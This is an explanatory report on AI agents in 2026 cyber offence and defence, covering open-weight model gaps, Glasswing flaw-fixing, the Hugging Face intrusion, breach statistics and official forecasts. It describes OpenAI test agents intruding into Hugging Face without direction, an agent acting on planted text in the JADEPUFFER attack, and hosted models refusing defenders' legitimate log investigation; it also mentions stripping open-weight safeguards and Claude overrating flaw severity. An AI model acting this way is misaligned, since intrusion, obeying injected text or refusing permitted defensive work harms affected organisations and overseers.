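These limits and the missing defenders distort the scores in opposite directions. Nobody knows which distortion is larger, but it probably depends on the target. A range like The Last Ones may accurately reflect, or even understate, what an agent could do against a small organisation that nobody is monitoring. It likely overstates what the agent could do against a bank with a security team on duty all night.

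### How far behind open-weight models are

An attacker who can't get past a company's safeguards can use an open-weight model, whose safeguards are often easy to remove. The time open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones is therefore roughly how long defenders have before anyone with enough computing power can use an ability seen in tests.

On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. On its index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

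Government testers using other methods have found similar or slightly smaller gaps. In July, AISI compared GLM-5.2 with earlier Claude models and put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The most recent comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December.

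| Tester | Open-weight model | Comparable closed models | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July, puzzles | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, July, ranges | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the spring | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December, ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 5 months |

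In AISI's July results, the gap looks larger on ranges than on puzzles, which would make sense if open-weight models are better at single skills than at keeping a long attack going. But AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence because it had so few ranges.

In July it was also unclear whether open-weight models would keep up after the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Test results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November, have largely settled that question. It performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a June model, on three new ranges with stronger security. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

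OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind closed ones, one could match Astra by March or April 2027. Anyone with suitable computers could then run a model capable of beating Zero Energy. But the gap could widen, since each new closed model may be harder to match than the last.

Price is unlikely to hold attackers back. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either of the two Claude models it resembled. An attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model, cost $1.19, so an attacker could try 1,000 targets for about $1,200. However, DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far into the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models even when it came out.

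## AI agents used to defend networks

An agent that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's maker. Defence involves several jobs, and people have handed some of them to agents much more readily than others. Before an attack, defenders have to find flaws and write fixes. Once an intruder is inside a network, they have to notice the intrusion, work out what the intruder has done and contain it, which means stopping it from going further.

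| Task | What agents do today | What people usually still do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Search code and test suspected flaws, largely by themselves | Check that each flaw is real and how serious it is |
| Writing fixes | Draft fixes and test them | Approve and release them |
| Spotting intrusions | Sort alarms and connect related ones | Decide which alarms need a response |
| Investigating intrusions | Read logs and reconstruct what happened | Choose the questions and judge the answers |
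| Containing intrusions | Lock an account or cut off a machine, where the owner allows it | Make most of the decisions and rebuild damaged systems |

The harm that mistakes can do probably explains much of this pattern. A programmer might lose an afternoon to an agent's report of a flaw that doesn't exist, but a museum can't sell tickets if an agent wrongly cuts off its web server on the first day of a big exhibition.

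### Finding flaws and fixing them

In August 2025, the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested the first two jobs together. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source software, and seven teams' systems had to find them, prove they existed and fix them. The rules prohibited any human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second.

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and fixed 43 (68 per cent), up from 37 and 25 per cent in the semi-final a year earlier. A company that used only one of the systems should expect it to find and fix fewer. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) adds that a fix took 45 minutes on average and each task cost about $152.

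The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. CyberScoop reported that they fixed 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C ones. They had done about equally well in both languages on the planted flaws. Planted flaws may be easier to fix than accidental ones, but six C flaws are too small a sample to be sure.

Google uses one AI tool, Big Sleep, to look for flaws and another, CodeMender, to fix them. It has offered CodeMender to customers since July 2026. Poireault (2026) reports in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* that CodeMender builds and runs exploits in a sealed test environment to check that a flaw is exploitable. In a May announcement, Google said its efforts "prove" AI can be a powerful tool for defenders, but it did not say how many flaws either tool had found or fixed.

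In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models to search important software for flaws. By late May, the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser.

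Companies can often fix their own code quickly. Anthropic reported that by late May, Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before, and the latest release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual. Microsoft expected the number of fixes it released to keep growing for some time. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a company's code and suggests fixes, fixed over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. A person still has to approve each fix before it goes into use, according to SecurityWeek.

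### Four per cent fixed, or twelve

Open-source software is harder to fix because the people who maintain it are often volunteers. Anthropic reports the flaws it finds in such software to these maintainers and keeps a public ledger of the results. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a count by the security company VulnCheck, based on the ledger's update of 2 November 2026. VulnCheck found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that maintainers knew about, so about 4 per cent of the flaws known to maintainers were marked as fixed.

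Anthropic's (2026) dashboard for the same day lists 629 flaws fixed out of 5,087 reported, or about 12 per cent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered Anthropic's report, while the 217 include only entries with the status "fixed". The higher figure is therefore the better measure of how many flaws have been fixed. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products.

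The trend in fixes also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argues that fixing has nearly stopped, because the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and November. But over about the same period the dashboard's count rose from 421, a figure reported by VulnCheck's own researcher in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), to 629. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) noted in May that the dashboard showed 97 fixes for 1,596 reports, or 6 per cent.

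Flaws are still being fixed, but slowly. Even if all 629 fixes went to flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, three-fifths of those flaws would still have been open more than five months later. The true share could be lower, because Anthropic has since stopped counting many duplicate reports, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

Some of the unfixed reports describe nothing that needs fixing. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without that review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for every finding. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have assessed 25 of the reports they received and decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and the other six were minor. Claude also tends to overstate how serious flaws are. Of the flaws that both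 Claude and maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way.

Agents have sped up the search for flaws far more than the human work that follows it. False reports make the share of flaws that get fixed look lower than it is, but they still take up maintainers' time. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, citing an "avalanche" from all sources, so attackers can now read those reports as soon as the maintainers can. Anthropic also has confirmed flaws that it hasn't yet found time to report.

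Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. It therefore has an interest in criticising a rival source, just as Anthropic has an interest in praising its own models. Of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knew of only two that attackers had exploited, which supports Anthropic's critics but is also reassuring.

### How Hugging Face used AI against its intruders

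Hugging Face used agents for the next two jobs, spotting and investigating an attack, in the July 2026 intrusion into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says a language model sorts the alarms from its monitoring systems, and that connecting several of these alarms revealed the break-in. People apparently took longer to respond, since OpenAI's agents spread through several internal systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff "in minutes, any day of the week".

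The company then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions. The agents rebuilt the sequence of events, listed the passwords and keys that the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. That is the company's own estimate, but models have an obvious advantage over tired people in reading long logs.

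The first models Hugging Face tried were little help because the commercial services' safeguards blocked its requests. The requests contained thousands of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

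The refusals affected the investigation, but Hugging Face doesn't link them to any delay in shutting the intruders out in its disclosure. It says its staff contained the intrusion by closing the flaws, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the credentials.

### Do safeguards hurt defenders more than attackers?

In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) called the episode the strongest case yet that restrictions on AI models, though meant to make people safer, are making software harder to secure. He argues that the best American models increasingly refuse to help defenders, and reports that Fable even refused to proofread his article. Attackers, he says, can use Chinese open-weight models that have few restrictions, and can remove those that remain.

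Hugging Face advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, but said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

The episode is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct defenders, but poor evidence about whether they obstruct attackers. For the test, OpenAI had made its intruding agents less likely to refuse requests, so they never had to get past the safeguards a criminal would face. OpenAI's safeguards did block requests from the Chinese-speaking attacker that Unit 42 investigated.

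Willison's argument also depends on how much each side loses when it has to use an open-weight model. Hugging Face seems to have lost little, since GLM-5.2 could read the log. An attacker who needs a new exploit against a well-protected browser may lose a lot, because the best closed models are months ahead at writing such exploits. But most attackers in the 2026 cases used known flaws and stolen passwords, and a weaker model may be good enough for that. Safeguards on the best models probably hinder ambitious attackers more than ordinary ones. Among defenders, they probably hurt small organisations most, because these can't run a large model themselves.

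AI companies have mainly responded by relaxing safeguards for defenders they have vetted. Since May, Anthropic has let approved security professionals use its models with fewer restrictions. In August, it announced that Claude Security customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). They receive the findings but can't give the model other instructions, which makes misuse harder. In October, the company merged its access programmes into three tiers, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

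Scanning code would not have helped Hugging Face read its log. Approval in advance might have helped, but a company that applies only after an intruder gets in could lose valuable time waiting for an answer, and the museum would probably not have applied.

### When nobody approves the response

AI agents were on both sides of the Hugging Face intrusion, but people could still keep up. The intrusion lasted about four days, and staff made the decisions that ended it. Most of the other agent attacks of 2026 took hours, though some individual steps took seconds. A person on duty can respond within hours, but an organisation with nobody on duty at night has a much stronger reason to let software respond by itself.

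False alarms are the main argument against letting security software disconnect machines automatically. Suppose a museum's software examines 10,000 events a day and mistakes one harmless event in 10,000 for an attack. If it disconnects a machine each time, it will do so wrongly about once a day. If the museum has one real intrusion a year, there will be about 365 wrongful disconnections for each justified one. Even if the software made a hundredth as many mistakes, there would still be three or four.

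The mistakes might still be acceptable if each one shut down one office computer for five minutes and stopping the real intrusion saved the museum's donor list. They would be unacceptable in a hospital if the software could switch off the machines in an operating theatre. How much autonomy is safe therefore depends on how often the agent is right, what it may switch off, and how easily somebody can undo its actions.

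Automated defence has already done serious harm without any AI agent. In July 2024 a faulty update to security software from the company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded flights around the world. The crashes did not result from an automated decision that those computers were under attack, but they show how a single mistake in a widely used defence can stop everything it protects. Containment can be disruptive even when people decide on it. The European Commission's own precautions caused part of the disruption to its services in October.

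AI defences have caused smaller problems, including two described above. Safeguards misclassified Hugging Face's investigators as attackers, and inaccurate reports took up curl maintainers' time. Neither case involved an agent shutting down something it should have left running.

The fear that attackers will manipulate defensive agents comes more from how the agents work than from recorded harm. An agent investigating an intrusion has to read what the intruder left behind, which can include instructions meant for the agent. The agent in the JADEPUFFER ransomware attack acted on planted text, and a defender's agent could do the same. If the museum's agent could both read logs and disconnect machines, an attacker might trick it into shutting down the museum's network, which would do some of the damage of ransomware with much less effort.

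Automated defences could also plausibly retaliate against the wrong party. If Hugging Face had used a system that automatically struck back at the source of the intrusion, it would have hit the cloud customer whose program OpenAI's agents had taken over as a base. Hugging Face still didn't know whose agents they were when it disclosed the intrusion, three days after shutting them out. An automatic system would have had to identify the attacker within seconds and with less information.

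### Whether attackers gain first and defenders later

Many people who expect AI to help defenders eventually also expect trouble first. Anthropic argued in May that AI now finds flaws much faster than people can fix them, and that attackers will soon have models that are equally good at finding them. It said developers will later use such models to remove flaws before releasing software, so attackers will have less to exploit.

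Defenders are supposed to benefit from getting the best models first, but the head start helps only if maintainers fix flaws before attackers get comparable models. Glasswing began in April 2026. By November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that performed about as well as Mythos 5 in simulated network attacks, and maintainers had fixed only about an eighth of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported.

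A released fix also protects only the people who install it. It may increase the danger to everyone else, because attackers can turn it into an exploit, as the tool that Google found in November did. The credit-rating company Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to the headline of an October 2026 Infosecurity Magazine article. If AI cuts the time it takes to write an exploit from weeks to hours while owners still take months to install fixes, faster fixing by developers could leave the museum worse off.

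The optimistic long-run forecast assumes that defenders can eventually run out of flaws to find and fix. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks, 14 of them of high severity. Shortly afterwards, Mythos Preview helped Mozilla find 271 more. A search with one model may therefore miss many flaws that the next model can find. Defenders would have to repeat the search with each new model, ideally before attackers got access to it.

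They would also have to be very thorough, because an attacker may need only one flaw. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, defenders find and fix 50, and an attacker finds ten of the original 100 at random. The attacker will almost certainly have found at least one that is still unfixed. If defenders fix 95, the attacker still has a 42 per cent chance of having found one.

Those odds improve a great deal if both sides tend to find the same flaws, because each fix is then more likely to remove one that an attacker has. This seems to be happening. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. But this also makes each delay in fixing a flaw more dangerous, since an attacker is more likely to have it already.

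From 1 January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers less time to fix the flaws it reports before it publishes the details. The period will fall from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws, and to 45 for the rest. The company argues that the 90-day period assumed that fixes move at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw, and that "neither assumption holds today".

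Anthropic has good evidence that the second assumption has failed, but its own dashboard suggests that open-source software is still fixed largely at human speed. If maintainers can't meet the new deadlines, Anthropic will publish details of flaws that attackers can still exploit. It promises to include a fix or a workaround with its reports where possible, and to negotiate the timetable for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure. Whether the change benefits defenders will depend on how many maintainers these measures help to meet the deadline.

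Some defences work even if attackers find a flaw first. Developers can remove features that few people use, or stop outsiders from reaching them, so that attackers can't exploit any flaws in them. This is called reducing the attack surface. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Claude looked for such opportunities in 25 open-source projects. The security researcher Halvar Flake called the approach "the one thing that reliably works". The museum could similarly block its accounts computer from reaching its file server. The thief could still get in through the ticketing software, but would find it harder to reach the list of donors.

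## What counts of attacks and software flaws show

If AI agents have made cyberattacks much more common, national totals should have risen. Several did rise steeply in the autumn of 2026, but the counts don't record whether an agent was involved, and the agencies that reported more attacks using AI gave no numbers.

### Official reports of a rise

On 24 November Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Its statement, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, is about agent frameworks built for security testing that attackers have adopted. According to Martin, organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The agency said attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

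The NCSC said that frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. This supports the fear that existing attackers will hit more targets in less time. The agency also said the frameworks offered nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get. That is some evidence against the fear that attackers will gain new abilities, but it is little evidence about beginners, who are not typical attackers.

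Without figures, "marked" could mean a rise from 5 incidents to 20 or from 200 to 800. Part of the rise may also come from better detection. Once an agency publishes the traces a framework leaves, defenders will recognise more of its attacks even if the number of attacks has not grown.

The FBI issued a similar warning on 5 December. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the campaigns had run since at least October and targeted organisations worldwide, including governments and law enforcement. The FBI called them "SI-enabled" because an executive order requires it to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The FBI named no victims or culprits. Earlier that week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

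The Hacker News used the word "autonomous" in its headline, *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). The FBI's own phrase, quoted in Constantin's *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (2026), was more cautious. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) adds that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

ThreatRoundup also relays one of the few relevant numbers. Between 1 June and 24 November, a search of internet data found 8,427 exposed control panels for Artex, the framework reportedly used against the European Commission. About 90 per cent of them first appeared after the tool was removed from GitHub, a code-sharing site, on 8 October, so the removal evidently didn't stop it spreading. But this is a count of copies of the tool, not of attacks or attackers. Some copies belong to researchers and professional testers, one attacker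 may run several, and careful attackers don't leave their panels exposed.

### Japan's 830 reports in 16 days

Japan has published much more precise figures. Its Personal Information Protection Commission requires companies to report a breach within three to five days of discovering it. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the commission received fewer than 200 reports a month from April to June and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The total since April was 2,094, compared with 1,256 in all of the previous fiscal year. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives a figure of 303 for September.

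The commission received fewer than 7 reports a day in spring, about 10 in September and about 52 in early October. October would have averaged about 27 a day even if nobody had filed another report that month. But in the last days of October, an insurer, a discount retailer, a video-game publisher and an airline all announced possible leaks.

The reporting rules could account for some of the jump. Companies report a breach when they discover it, so a theft in July can appear in October's count, and news of other companies' breaches may prompt a company to check its own systems. The October figures are also preliminary, and the commission had never released preliminary figures before. It may later find that some reports describe the same breach or no breach at all. But the rules didn't change, so they can't have caused the jump by themselves. Companies would also have had to become much better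 at finding or reporting breaches within a few weeks.

A shared cause is more plausible. When an attacker breaks into a cloud provider, every customer whose data was exposed may have to file a report, and Nippon.com says such incidents are increasingly common. Tuoi Tre News' *Data breaches via outsourced services surge in Japan* (2026) describes a private survey that found a surge in breaches through outside services such as email distribution platforms. At September's rate, the commission would have received about 160 reports in 16 days, about 670 fewer than it did. Four break-ins on the scale of the ShinyHunters case, which affected about 200 customers of one software provider, would be enough to produce the extra reports.

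The jump could also come from a few campaigns in which the same people used one method against many companies, as did the criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. Each break-in would be separate, but the number of attackers might not have risen. The count could fall just as suddenly if the police caught the attackers or companies fixed the weakness they used.

Nippon.com reports that many of the breaches "are thought to be engineered" with AI, but does not say who thinks so or why. The best evidence for a link is the timing, since the NCSC and the FBI saw attacks using agent frameworks spread in the same months. A few large break-ins at suppliers would fit the timing equally well, though agents may have carried those out too. The commission could narrow down the possible explanations by publishing how many of the 830 reports trace back to the same supplier.

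### Twice as many flaws

Published vulnerabilities have risen even more clearly. VulnCheck counted 100,222 new flaws in 2026 by 13 November, more than twice the 48,150 for the whole of 2025 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). It says researchers found most of the new flaws with AI's help (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). According to VulnCheck, the share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 per cent (Cornelißen, 2026).

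If the total number of flaws doubles and the share that are exploited stays the same, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. At 1.4 per cent, the 2025 total would include about 670 exploited flaws and the 2026 total about 1,400. The museum's staff would have twice as many dangerous flaws to check for.

The actual increase was smaller than that, because the share was higher in 2025. In 2025, VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, or 1.8 per cent of the number published (VulnCheck, 2026). By 13 November 2026 it had added 1,363 that year, 54 per cent more than in all of 2025. The share had been falling since a peak of 2.7 per cent in late 2023, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

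The share really has been steady within 2026, but the number of exploited flaws has risen sharply. The table splits the year using VulnCheck's count of 495 for the first half. The numbers of published flaws for the two parts of the year are estimates based on VulnCheck's figure of 1.4 per cent.

| Period | Flaws published | Newly listed as exploited | Listed per day | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
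| 2025 | 48,150 | 884 | 2.4 | 1.8% |
| January to June 2026 | About 35,000 | 495 | 2.7 | 1.4% |
| 1 July to 13 November 2026 | About 65,000 | 868 | 6.4 | 1.3% |

VulnCheck added exploited flaws to its list more than twice as fast after June as before. Much of the increase probably came in the autumn, because Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines VulnCheck's list with several others, had counted only 674 exploited flaws in the first eight months of the year.

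### Why the totals are hard to interpret

VulnCheck gets the 1.4 per cent by dividing the number of flaws newly listed as exploited, whatever their age, by the number newly published, so it is not the chance that attackers will exploit a newly published flaw. Of the 495 flaws it listed in the first half of 2026, 148 had been public for more than a year. Zero Day Clock declines to divide one count by the other because more organisations may now register flaws, which increases the number published but not the number that attackers exploit.

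AI is therefore only one reason for the surge in published flaws. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, adds that organisations have been clearing backlogs and that there is more software to examine. But AI's contribution seems to have been larger than forecasters expected. In June, Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* reported a forecast for the whole year, and by mid-November the actual total had exceeded it by half. Many of the extra flaws may matter less, since Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) says that the proportion rated critical has roughly halved as the total has grown.

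Counts of exploited flaws depend heavily on who compiles them. In November VulnCheck published many flaws in OpenEMR, a free program for medical records, and put vulnerable decoy copies of it online. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that the first attacks came the next day. Over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws, from 12 internet addresses. VulnCheck added all eight flaws to its list of exploited flaws, but CISA's list had none of them.

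New sources of data can also raise the count. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) quotes VulnCheck as saying that CrowdSec, a security company VulnCheck had only recently added as a source, became one of the main sources to report exploitation first in 2025. Better detection may also explain some of the increase since June, but it would have had to improve very quickly to explain all of it.

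A different definition can reverse the trend. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) counts only newly disclosed flaws with high severity scores. By that measure, the number exploited rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025, and the exploited share rose from less than 0.1 per cent in 2022 to 0.8 per cent in 2025. The exploited share reported by VulnCheck fell between late 2023 and 2026. Both companies may have counted correctly, but neither percentage is a good measure of how dangerous the internet has become.

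It is also unclear whether attackers are getting faster. VulnCheck found that the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But about 200 flaws were exploited within a month of publication, similar to earlier years, and the proportion exploited by the day of publication fell from 29 to 23 per cent. The median can fall because fewer old flaws are added to the list of exploited flaws.

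### Whether the two British statements conflict

*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) covered the NCSC's annual report. Officials pointed to the surge in published flaws, but experts had "not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation". This seems to conflict with the marked rise that the NCSC reported three weeks later.

The two statements may be about different things. The early November one compares exploitation with the number of flaws found, while the later one is about attacks. Attackers can carry out many more attacks without using any more flaws, as the OpenEMR decoys showed, and they have plenty of old ones to use. Sultan (2026), in *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*, reports that Verizon, the American telecoms company, found that organisations had fully fixed only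 about a quarter of the flaws on CISA's list that were detected in their systems. Attackers were still using the older ones. An agent may also get in through an exposed password key, to use the NCSC's example. That adds to the number of attacks but not to any list of exploited flaws.

The word "corresponding" also matters, because exploitation rose in the first half of 2026, but much less than the number of published flaws. VulnCheck's list grew by 10 per cent over the previous six months, while the number of published flaws grew by 45 per cent. If the experts were relying on figures like these, they were right about the first half of the year. VulnCheck warned at the time that flaws are often exploited months or years after publication, and its later figures suggest that exploitation had begun to catch up by the time the annual report appeared. The two statements are compatible, but the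 earlier one offered little reassurance about the autumn.

### What nobody has counted

None of the totals reliably identifies attacks by agents. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers discovered with AI's help, or 1.3 per cent, about the same rate as for flaws in general. But attackers may have exploited any of the 14 by hand, because the data show only that AI helped find the flaws. Other records rely on news coverage. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents includes an entry titled *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks*, which qualified, according to its machine-written explanation, because an article "explicitly mentions AI agents". This one entry covers a Google report on many attacks. A count of such entries could rise because journalists wrote more about agents, or stay level while attacks multiplied.

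The totals are also poor measures of damage. NotPetya did a lot of damage but would have added very little to a count of campaigns. Of Japan's 830 reports in early October, 588 involved fewer than 100,000 people and four involved more than 10 million, but each report counts once. The total of 260 million people since April is about twice Japan's population because it counts many people several times. It also leaves out financial and telecoms firms. None of these figures includes money lost or services interrupted.

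The hardest thing to estimate is how many attacks there would have been without AI. Suppose criminals attack 100 museums a month by hand, then start using agents for 60 of those attacks. An agency would see AI-assisted attacks rise from none to 60 a month, but museums would be attacked no more often than before. The NCSC's statement could be true in such a case, although the lower costs it describes make some additional attacks likely. Exploitation was also rising before agent frameworks became common. Rapid7 counted 7 exploited severe flaws in 2022 and 146 in 2025, so some of the increase in 2026 would probably have happened anyway.

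The NCSC, CISA and the FBI may have enough case records to compare attackers before and after they adopted a framework, but none of them has published even a monthly count of attacks that involved agents.

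## What officials predict and what rules have been proposed

Officials have published more forecasts of AI-enabled attacks than counts of them. Some of these forecasts are now old enough to check against the events of 2026, but checking them requires knowing what the forecasters meant by "automated" or "autonomous" and what odds they gave.

### What the NCSC expected by 2027

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made the most precise forecast. Its assessment of 7 May 2025, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, described "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" as "unlikely to 2027" and added, "Skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop."

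British intelligence analysts share a scale called the probability yardstick, which assigns a range of probabilities to each term, such as "unlikely", so that readers know how sure the analysts are. The table shows the terms and how the NCSC has used them in forecasts about AI. The scale also includes "highly unlikely", which means 10 to 20 per cent.

| Term | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|
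| Remote chance | Up to 5% | Everyone has access to AI for defence by 2027 |
| Unlikely | 25 to 35% | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks to 2027 |
| Realistic possibility | 40 to 50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or stay the same |
| Likely | 55 to 75% | Attackers use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028 |
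| Highly likely | 80 to 90% | AI-powered malware features in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 |
| Almost certain | 95% or more | AI tools make attackers better at exploiting known flaws by 2027 |

The NCSC therefore gave fully automated advanced attacks a chance of between one in four and one in three, so one such attack before the deadline would not prove the agency wrong.

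No documented attack by a hostile group has yet been both fully automated and advanced. The JADEPUFFER ransomware attack comes closest to full automation, since an agent did nearly everything after entry. But a person chose the victim, and the agent relied on known flaws and lost the encryption key. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were more advanced, because they found and used zero-days. Nobody directed them to attack the company. That intrusion could be counted as the event the NCSC considered unlikely, although the NCSC was writing about spies and criminals, who don't have OpenAI's unreleased models or computing power.

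The claim that skilled people "will need" to stay in the loop looks weaker now that GPT-6 Astra has beaten AISI's Zero Energy range without an expert's guidance, though no security team was trying to stop it. Attackers may keep supervising their agents long after they need to, as GTG-1002's operators may have done. The NCSC's own tone has changed since 2025. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on 1 December, described the progress of the best models as changing "the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency wants organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours.

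Other parts of the 2025 assessment have held up well. The NCSC expected most attackers to use or adapt commercial and open-source models, as the people who misused Claude Code, Hermes and Artex did. It also expected AI to improve existing methods rather than create new kinds of attack, which is consistent with what Anthropic and Microsoft have since reported.

The agency was less successful in predicting who would benefit. It thought that in the near term only highly capable states could use AI to its full potential in advanced operations. Yet a criminal suspected of being a ShinyHunters affiliate used agents to do nearly all the work of taking login tokens from more than 40 companies. "Full potential" is vague enough that the forecast could still be correct. The NCSC also warned that "technical surprise is likely", which on the yardstick means a better than even chance.

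### "12 to 18 months away"

Axios reported in November 2025 that experts had been warning for months that fully autonomous attacks were 12 to 18 months away. It defined these as operations that AI agents carry out from start to finish "with minimal human input". This definition is looser than the NCSC's because it does not require the attack to be advanced. It includes delegated attacks and might include supervised attacks with only a few approvals.

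The experts were about right if only delegated attacks count. Assuming they made the forecast in the summer of 2025, they expected the first such attacks between the summer and the end of 2026. In May 2026, an agent searched for and attacked servers in China on one instruction, though it failed to get in. The JADEPUFFER attack followed in late June. The experts' forecast was too late if attacks with a few human approvals also count, because GTG-1002 was already running its campaign in September 2025, perhaps while some of them were still giving the forecast.

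The experts and the NCSC could both be right, because an attack can be autonomous without being advanced. The experts' forecast also didn't require the attacks to succeed.

### Forecasts of the next two years

On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a joint warning about advanced AI. The law firm Mishcon de Reya called such a statement rare in *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026). The agencies said AI would fundamentally transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months", as Martin reported. Their forecast was about what AI would make possible, and could come true even if people continued to direct every attack.

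Three months later, Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since the warning, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. He added that it was still unclear what the "fundamental transformation" would be. In late November, five months after the alert, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The agencies were right to expect change within months, but they set no measure of a transformation, so nobody can show whether it has arrived.

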